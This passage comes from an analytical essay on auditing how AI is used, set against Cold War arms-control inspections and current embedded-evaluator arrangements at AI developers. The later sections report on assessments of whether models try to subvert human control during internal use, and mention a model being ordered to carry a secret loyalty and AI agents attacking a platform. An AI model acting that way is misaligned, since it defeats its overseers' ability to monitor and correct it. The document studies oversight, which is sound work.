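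The basic model also assumes no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because B may be punished even if it complies. This matters for use audits because a test that is rarely wrong can still fail an honest ministry nearly every month.

### A leader who expects to stay ahead

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, raises an objection that no improvement in the audit would answer. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. Both countries might want this warning if each expected the other to keep developing AI and neither expected a small lead to become permanent. But a country that believed its lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage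 would have no reason to join, because the warning would help its rival catch up or prepare.

This seems to contradict the result that a deal is always possible when nothing leaks. But in the model, A compensates B for agreeing, however strong B's position is. A leader that expects to end up with 15 of the 20 without a deal will want at least 15 with one, so its rival would have to concede in advance most of what it fears losing. Neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious way to provide such compensation, or to assure the other that it would continue after the lead had gone. The result still holds in the model, but the objection makes it much less useful for the hardest case.

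Some American writers already take the confident leader's position. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI agreements because it is behind and would gain if everyone slowed down. They also expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules, and they want the United States to deny China advanced chips instead of negotiating. The essay is advocacy and offers little evidence for its account of Chinese intentions. But even *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper by researchers who work on verification, acknowledges that international cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve the American lead.

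The objection is weaker against a use audit than against a limit on development. For example, a leader could keep training bigger models while showing that it does not use them to attack the computers that control nuclear weapons, and it would give up only that use. But it would still refuse to rule out any use through which it hoped to benefit from its lead, and those may be the uses its rival most wants to check. A leader that is unsure how long its lead will last also has a reason to accept audits now, while it can still influence the terms.

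### Civilian and military uses that look alike

AI also has features that have made arms control fail in other fields. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

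| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on spying or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites from the 1970s: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections were tolerable because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Satellites were a harder case, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. By then armies and businesses both relied on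 satellites, so inspections would have exposed too much, and three rounds of talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone." They expect military AI to fall into it because any sign of what a system is for would be hidden in its code, and because AI will be part of so many other things that states will not let inspectors look. This is a forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies. The comparison also holds the quality of monitoring constant, which a use audit would change. Two AI systems that look identical from outside may receive very different instructions, so the log of instructions is a good place to look for the difference, and an enclave could keep the rest of the log private. A use audit is therefore aimed at both problems, although nobody has shown that it can solve either between hostile states.

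For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, but states could then respond only after the damage. A fast audit of use might let them respond sooner, because an order appears in the log before all its effects occur. Harack and colleagues instead prefer agreements about chips and the creation of models, partly because nobody yet knows which uses of AI will matter most, and controlling the inputs covers many uses at once. The two approaches are more complementary than this disagreement suggests, because an audit of use can cover only the machines on the verifier's list, and the list doesn't show what people ordered those machines to do.

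### Better analysis also helps spies

Daley also argues that progress in AI could make audits harder to accept. An analyst can use the software that finds a prohibited training run to draw conclusions from data that looks harmless. A series of certificates may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computers are. The analyst could combine these with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. The audited party also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from records the verifier stores today. Cankaya's proposal to keep old records for later screening makes this worry worse.

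Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides. This leaves more doubt about whether the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. One precedent is the 1963 dispute over nuclear test inspections.

The worked example shows why better analysis could do more harm than good. It would raise both τ and W_oA. Once τ is above the threshold, raising it further adds little. But in the middle column of the leakage table, raising W_oA from 11 to 11.3 would end the deal.

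As a remedy, Daley proposes a design requirement called filterability. The audit should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the audited party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that this could work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. The loop is also conjecture, drawn from arms control history and not from any AI agreement. The loop seems least likely to affect a monthly pass-or-fail result on a committed log, because that result reveals very little even to a brilliant analyst. It is more likely to affect the chip counts and network recorders that show whether the log is complete. Before signing an agreement, a state could use its own best AI to analyze trial data from the audit and see what a rival might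 learn.

### When the verifier is a court, a legislature or the public

In the model, A is a rival that might attack. A court, by contrast, gains almost nothing from learning the names of a ministry's informants, and the danger is that someone else will get the names from the court. Opposition legislators are closer to being rivals, since they want the minister's job and could use an embarrassing but legal request in the next campaign. Coe and Vaynman note that governments hide corruption and internal dissent from domestic enemies as well as foreign ones. They also report that Soviet leaders in the 1980s came to believe that their military opposed inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. A cryptographic audit would hide waste as effectively as it hides informants. This would reassure officials, but a legislature that wanted to know about the waste would have to find out some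 other way.

Domestic audits depend less on consent, at least in principle. A court can order a ministry to submit to an audit, and a legislature can make the ministry's budget depend on one, even if the ministry gains nothing from it. But the audit still needs an effective penalty behind it. In the first condition, B behaves because it loses the surplus when A catches it. A minister whose party controls the legislature may lose nothing, in which case even certain detection will not deter misuse. A minister who expects to leave office within a year may also care little about later rewards and penalties, which amounts to a low δ. And if a leader used AI to seize power, an audit that reported the plot afterwards would come too late to be useful.

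The trade-off is milder for an audited company. Harack and colleagues think methods good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies would probably protect commercial secrets too. A company that dislikes the result usually cannot rewrite the law, although it may be able to move the work to another country.

Cryptography could make the most difference when the verifier is the public. A government could never show citizens the log, because foreign intelligence services would see it too. It could instead publish a proof that anyone can check, and people who distrust the government could have it checked by experts they choose. But only someone with a security clearance could read a task the test flagged, and citizens would have to trust that person's word on whether the task broke the rule.

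## Comparing with arms inspections that states accepted or refused

A fair comparison with arms inspections should include evidence that powerful states accept intrusive inspections, such as the treaty that let Soviet officers live outside a rocket plant in Utah, as well as evidence that they don't, such as Iraq. It should cover the same questions for each case: who inspected whom, what the inspectors could see, what each side feared, and why it ended as it did.

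The most useful precedents are those in which the same party changed its mind. Moscow refused inspections of its medium-range missiles in the early 1980s but accepted them in 1987. It accepted inspections of its long-range missiles under two successive treaties, then refused them in 2022. The weapons changed little in either case, so changes in the weapons cannot explain the reversals.

### The INF Treaty

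The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Earlier agreements had covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. The Soviet SS-20's launcher could move at night, so satellites could not show that every missile was gone or that the factories had stopped making them.

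In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. Coe and Vaynman found that Moscow refused because it expected the visits to expose the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons in general, including missiles the treaty would allow. American officials had the same worry about their stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods, and eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal. Inspections were not the only obstacle, as the Soviets walked out in November 1983 when new American missiles arrived in West Germany.

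Some American officials may never have wanted Moscow to accept the inspections they proposed. A retrospective in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes members of the Reagan administration who opposed any obtainable agreement and therefore argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections, which were deliberately unrealistic. By 1987, according to Time magazine, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies were resisting the American plan for inspections at 24 hours' notice because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American facilities, and "nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be," said Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that most of the 1987 proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side.

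This should make people cautious about governments that call for strict verification of AI. A government gives up nothing by demanding what the other side is certain to refuse, so the demand is weak evidence of what that government would allow at home.

Both sides changed their positions before they agreed. From 1986 the Americans worked on a narrower plan, with permanent access to only one production site. Gorbachev's government had decided that inspectors might embarrass its generals but would not weaken the country. Inspection had also been tried on a small scale. Under the Stockholm Document of September 1986, 35 states agreed that any of them could send four officers to observe another's large military exercises, and the host had no right to refuse. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history, counts only five such inspections in 1987.

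The INF Treaty went much further, giving the two sides the right to a combined total of more than 340 inspections in the first year. American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and five West European countries. Escorts went everywhere with the teams. The United States expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. It took the risk of spying seriously enough to let the director of the FBI choose one of the new inspection agency's three deputy directors.

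The hardest site was a factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages, with a second stage 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage 3.07 metres long. The negotiators based the inspections on that difference. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, describes the arrangement. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night, but they could not enter it. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could look inside an open canister of their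 choice.

Coe and Vaynman credit the Americans with devising the sensor, but according to the official history, Soviet negotiators proposed letting the inspectors use such devices. Each side probably wanted a measurement that would settle the question and reveal little else. The two sides still quarrelled over the American scanner, CargoScan, once it reached Votkinsk. According to a later page of the history on the Federation of American Scientists site, they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet objections and kept the scanner within the treaty's terms.

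For the sake of reciprocity, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. They had less to look for than the American inspectors did, because the United States was not assembling a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Equal inspection rights seem to have been enough for both governments, even though the Soviet side had to open 130 sites and the American side 31.

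In testimony published as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director conceded that inspections under the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had no hidden INF missile on their territory. The Senate approved the treaty even though inspectors could check only the listed sites and could not show completeness, meaning that nothing was missing from the list. Audits of AI use can also have this gap.

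*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, by Bohlen, Burns and two colleagues, all of whom took part in the negotiations, records that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. According to figures on the Federation of American Scientists site, the United States made 452 inspections, in addition to its permanent watch at Votkinsk, and hosted 270 foreign teams. The right to inspect lapsed in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. In 2019, eighteen years after that right lapsed, the United States withdrew from the treaty, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. It is hard to know whether continued inspections would have caught that missile, since inspectors could visit only specified places.

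### START I and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, applied similar methods to long-range missiles and bombers. New START replaced it in 2011 and reduced the number of short-notice inspections allowed each year from 28 to 18, although the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each inspection under the new treaty covered more.

New START also made inspections more precise by counting the warheads actually on board each missile, whereas START I had assumed a number for each missile type. On arrival at a missile base, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, then chose one missile to check. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. The covers hid the warheads' design but left their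 number visible, and a secure enclave attempts the same separation with encryption. Because the host did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, any false entry on the list risked detection. A use audit that samples from a committed log relies on the same unpredictability.

Both sides used the right heavily. Each carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) gives a total of 328 before the visits stopped in the spring of 2020. The treaty allowed at most 324 in its first nine years, so the two countries must have used almost every inspection allowed, including in the years after Russia annexed Crimea. Of these cases, this one provides the best evidence that rivals can make intrusive checks routine.

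Routine inspections stopped in March 2020, when the United States and Russia agreed to pause them because of the coronavirus. From mid-2021 the two governments discussed resuming them, without success. In August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States gave notice of an inspection and Russia refused it. The Arms Control Association reports that Moscow complained of "unilateral advantages" for the Americans and invoked a clause that lets a party temporarily exempt some facilities. Russia also claimed that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The State Department replied that the inspectors had the visas and flight routes they needed, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found no public evidence that the United States had turned any of them away.

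In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty altogether and stopped sending data. The United States withheld its own data in response. Russia said it would keep to the limits on weapons, and it may largely have done so. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, and the department could not rule out that it had gone slightly over. The United States could still detect a large violation with satellites and other intelligence, but it could no longer detect a small one.

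In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty ended. Washington did not reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States wanted an improved agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way (*How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026). Talks still had not begun at the end of September (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

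Relations between Russia and the United States had collapsed. Russia was at war with a country that the United States was arming, so it had less to gain from reassuring Washington and more to fear from American officers on its bases. Better ways of counting warheads would not have changed that. Nothing in this sequence of events suggests that an inspector stole a secret or that Russia was hiding a bad result.

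The pause probably also made it easier for Russia to refuse inspections. Before March 2020, refusing would have meant stopping a routine practice. Afterwards, inspections could resume only with a new decision, which Russia could decline to make. An automatic audit of AI use would not need visas or flights, and a pandemic would not interrupt it. But an operator can turn off a recorder for maintenance and then find reasons to leave it off. An agreement should therefore make the audit restart by default after any outage, with a deadline.

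### The test-ban talks of 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could pick up an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans, who feared secret tests, wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets feared spying, but their leader, Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year. The Americans asked for seven. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

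Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. As a rough estimate, if there had been 50 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, three random visits would have had a 6% chance of finding it and seven a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits would have satisfied a determined sceptic. The two governments also disagreed about how the inspections would work and about the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five might not have produced a ban.

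The sceptics were right that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker signal. How easily a country could cheat this way depended on the local geology, how hard it was to dig the cavity in secret and what other traces this would leave. Opponents of the ban assumed that all these factors would favour the cheat, while supporters assumed that cheating would be hard and that a country caught doing it would suffer badly. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, in which opponents can cite any imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

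In 1963 every extra inspection meant another foreign team on Soviet soil. With a cryptographic audit, an auditor who checks 30,000 entries in a committed log instead of 3,000 learns hardly any more secrets, apart from those in tasks that the test flags. The two sides would have less reason to argue over the number of checks, and would probably argue instead over the test and who looks at the flagged tasks.

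Joint technical work can narrow such disputes, though slowly. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. Daley sees this as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but doubts there are two decades to do the same for AI.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

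The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no standing inspection system. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added one, with international inspectors visiting laboratories and factories. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

Daley attributes the failure to disputes over commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological attack, and export controls. The technology made these disputes harder to resolve, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Governments also feared inspections of their defence research, because studying how to defend against a germ can look much like studying how to use it as a weapon.

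Rivals that could not agree to inspect fermenters may not agree to inspect data centres either. In both cases, private companies own much of the equipment, the same machine has innocent and forbidden uses, and a violation can take place in one room.

A use audit would address some of what went wrong. If an enclave could examine a company's records and output only a pass or a fail, the company would have less reason to worry about its trade secrets. But the argument over export controls was about which countries could buy which technology, and better inspections could not have resolved it. The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are an equivalent for AI. A government may refuse an audit until a dispute like that is settled, even if it has no objection to the audit itself.

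### Iraq in the 1990s

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors from its Special Commission (UNSCOM) to dismantle Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had lost the war and was under sanctions, so it had little choice but to admit them, and it had no right to inspect anyone in return.

Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once the sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that the weapons still existed. That belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

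Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so the inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, also guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest request would endanger the regime.

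An older explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman say no evidence supports this, though their account relies heavily on Koblentz's. Even readers who doubt their account should accept that a party with nothing left to hide about weapons can still have strong reasons to refuse inspections. If a ministry or an AI company turns down a use audit, that alone is poor evidence of misuse.

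The Iraqi case also shows the limits of a neutral verifier. UNSCOM belonged to the United Nations, yet an intelligence service infiltrated it. Code that both sides can read would be harder to infiltrate, but Saddam would still have faced a government that wanted him out of power whether or not he had weapons, so passing the inspection might not have helped him.

States may refuse inspections to hide weakness as well as wrongdoing. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the promise was worth. The First Lord of the Admiralty referred to "the bareness of the cupboard." An AI company might similarly resist an audit that revealed how few people oversee its internal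 systems. An audit that gave only a narrow pass-or-fail answer would spare the company that embarrassment, but it would also withhold information that outsiders might want.

### Scoring the agreements

Case studies are easy to pick to suit an argument, so a larger set helps. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. They did this at a two-day research sprint that a disarmament centre at Uppsala University organised in April 2026.

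| Agreement | Score | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspect each other |
| New START | 56.84 | The United States and Russia inspect each other |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | The United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 | International inspectors visit Iran |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | Members fly over each other's territory |
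| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | No standing inspections |

The score combines six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2. Automatic inspections, which a host cannot delay or reject, and coverage of the different phases of a weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the rules on satellites and other national monitoring have lower weights. The weights reflect the authors' judgement, and their online tool lets users adjust them and see how the ranking changes.

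Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The treaty on germ weapons, which are among the most dangerous, scored near the bottom. Wan and colleagues conclude that the strictest agreements owed more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were equally motivated and equally able to insist on rigorous checks. Agreements among many states tended to have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons.

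The scores do not establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. None of the six features measures symmetry, so the conclusion is an interpretation of the ranking. The Iran deal came fourth even though inspectors visited only one side. The list also contains only agreements that states reached, so it cannot include the full test ban that failed in 1963 or the biological weapons protocol. Finally, the scores cover only the written rules. New START has one of the highest scores, but Russia took no part in its verification for the treaty's last three years.

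Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely on reporting duties and on checks triggered by specific events, because deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain. Their scale treats depth of access as a single quantity, which suited human inspectors, who learned more the further in they went. A use audit would separate how much is examined from how much the inspector learns, because a program would read everything in the sample and the inspector would learn almost nothing from it. If states believed the inspector would learn so little, they might accept a depth of access that they have always refused to people. Nobody has yet tested whether they would believe it.

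### Which conditions hold for AI use

The cases suggest a few conditions that made acceptance easier. The table compares them and adds two of the audits considered earlier.

| | Did both sides face inspection? | Could inspectors be limited to what they needed? | Could other sources catch a large violation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes, at the factory gate | Partly | Accepted |
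| New START | Yes | Yes, with covered warheads | Yes | Accepted, then refused |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes, as proposed | In dispute | Partly | No ban on underground tests |
| Biological weapons protocol | Yes, as proposed | In dispute | Rarely | Rejected |
| Iraq | No | No | Rarely | Obstructed |
| Use audit between two rival states | Yes, if they agree to it | For the log, perhaps; for completeness, not yet | Rarely | Untried |
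| Use audit of a ministry by a parliament | No | For the log, yes | Sometimes | Untried |

Limited access looks like the most important condition. It is what changed between the two rounds of INF talks, and neither the Iraqi inspections nor the biological weapons protocol limited access enough to satisfy those who would be inspected. Cryptography also has the most to offer here. The inspectors at Votkinsk were tolerable because they stood at the gate with a scanner and did not see the secrets inside. A committed log and an enclave could similarly let inspectors check how AI is used without seeing secrets. The sensitivity of the site matters too. Coe and Vaynman note that the Iran deal gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because the bases held far more that an enemy could use. By the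 same reasoning, a government will probably accept an audit of AI in its tax office well before one in its army. Agreements usually protect sensitive sites through exemptions and managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits.

Two states can offer each other inspections, but most of the other parties cannot. A regulator cannot offer an AI company the right to inspect the regulator, and a parliament cannot trade audits with a ministry. Regulators and parliaments would have to rely on legal powers or some other reward. The Iran deal, in which one side accepted inspections in return for sanctions relief, is a better model for these cases than the INF Treaty. But the party offering a reward can withdraw it, as the United States did when it left the deal in 2018.

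AI use most clearly fails the condition about other sources. When Russia shut out the inspectors, American intelligence could still tell that there had been no large build-up, because missiles and submarines are big. Satellites can't show what officials typed into a language model, so if a state or company stopped an audit of AI use, the other side would soon know almost nothing. Verifiers will therefore want more from the audit than the Americans wanted from New START, and they will be slower to forgive an interruption. Whistleblowers, leaked documents and records held by other agencies can fill some of the gap when the audited ministry is in an open society, but they are much less dependable in a closed one.

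New START met all of these conditions and still broke down, so they do not guarantee that an agreement will last. Five cases are also too few to separate one cause from another, especially when the same two countries appear in most of them. The safest reading is that limited access and reciprocity make an agreement possible when both governments already want one, but will not keep a government in an agreement it has come to see as pointless.

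### Counting objects and examining decisions

The successful inspections all had something physical to count. An inspector with a scanner could check for an SS-20's 2.87-metre second stage without asking what the missile was for. Missiles also take years to build and are hard to move without leaving traces, whereas someone can delete a log entry in a moment or copy a model onto another machine within hours.

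A use audit has to examine what people decided, because the same request to an AI system can be honest research or the start of a smear campaign. Governments may find this harder to accept than having their weapons counted. INF inspectors could confirm that a missile had been destroyed without reading the Soviet general staff's orders. A log of AI use consists largely of orders, and an adverse finding could identify the person who gave them.

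The nearest precedents differ in whether states accepted inspection. The Stockholm Document covered large military exercises, which may be training or preparation for an attack. It required the host to invite foreign observers to any exercise above a threshold of 17,000 troops, so nobody had to judge the exercise's purpose, and states accepted this. In Iraq, confirming that the weapons programmes had ended would have meant questioning the people in the Special Security Office about their work, and Iraq fought hardest over that kind of access.

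A use audit may therefore be more likely to be accepted if it can replace a judgement about intentions with something a program can count, such as whether a named officer approved each target that a military system proposed. But people can satisfy a rule of this kind while defeating its purpose. Under the Stockholm agreement, an army could avoid inviting observers by limiting an exercise to 16,900 troops. Similarly, an officer could approve every target without looking at it.

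## Judging what frontier developers would accept

The chief executives who promised to host embedded assessors have started to do so. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began working inside Anthropic in August 2026, and in November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside groups. These arrangements are the best evidence so far of what a developer will open to outsiders and on what terms, though none of them is a use audit.

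A use audit of a developer would check what its executives and staff tell the company's models to do. It might test whether anyone had ordered a model to build a secret loyalty into its successor, or had used an unreleased model to break into a competitor's computers. The developer might gain customers' trust, proof that its rivals obey the same rules, a better defence in court and lighter regulation. But it would risk exposing trade secrets and customers' private data. It might also face delays, create evidence for people who sue it, and lose some freedom in how it uses its own models.

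### METR inside Anthropic

Six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as employee-like and compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

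The first big test of these terms came on 5 November, when METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including figures on how much the company used AI.

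METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. When an audit examines how a company works, removing only trade secrets can still remove most of the evidence.

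Anthropic did allow METR to publish unwelcome conclusions. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The report had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the claim anyway because of other evidence. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

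Anthropic widened METR's access between those two reviews, which is some evidence that a developer will stay in an audit after a bad result. That degree of acceptance is the hardest to observe. But METR had criticised the company's reasoning, not accused anyone of giving an improper order, and an executive whose own instructions were under review might react differently.

Nobody has asked METR to review such instructions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described embedded evaluators' role as checking that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess models and their training. An evaluator with access to internal tools might come across an abuse, but evaluators can measure how fast research is going from figures on total AI use, without reading what a particular executive asked for.

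### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests just before release miss internal use and do not show whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named the four groups. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

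| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
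| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail and states that the access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about such models. Outsiders most need audits of these models, because nobody outside the company can test them. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

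Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

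The missing messages would matter a lot in a use audit, because the reason for a suspicious request is often in a conversation between colleagues rather than the log.

Apollo's work comes closest to a use audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of the claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI has agreed to share its monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. The same systems could be set to look for forbidden instructions, but Apollo is looking for models that disobey. A model that carried out an executive's order to sabotage a competitor would not count as subversive.

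METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise with the same focus. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Four competitors accepted a check on internal AI at the same time, but it covered whether the agents would turn against the companies, which the companies also want to know.

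### How much assurance the arrangements give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. No one in the industry was doing better than this at the time. AAL-2 covers the whole company, requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The report recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined cheating, but neither it nor AAL-3 was yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

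By these definitions, METR's study of Anthropic probably reaches AAL-2 on its one question, because METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data. The OpenAI pilots are closer to AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2. Transluce will study one part of OpenAI's safety work for six weeks, mostly with material that OpenAI selects.

A use audit aimed at executives would need a higher level than either. Someone who gives an abusive order will usually try to hide it, so an audit that trusts the company's records will mainly catch careless people. The engineers who maintain the logs also work for the executives under audit. A ministry would at least have to search databases that other agencies may run, but a developer may own the model, the logging software and the machines.

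### What Apple's customers can check

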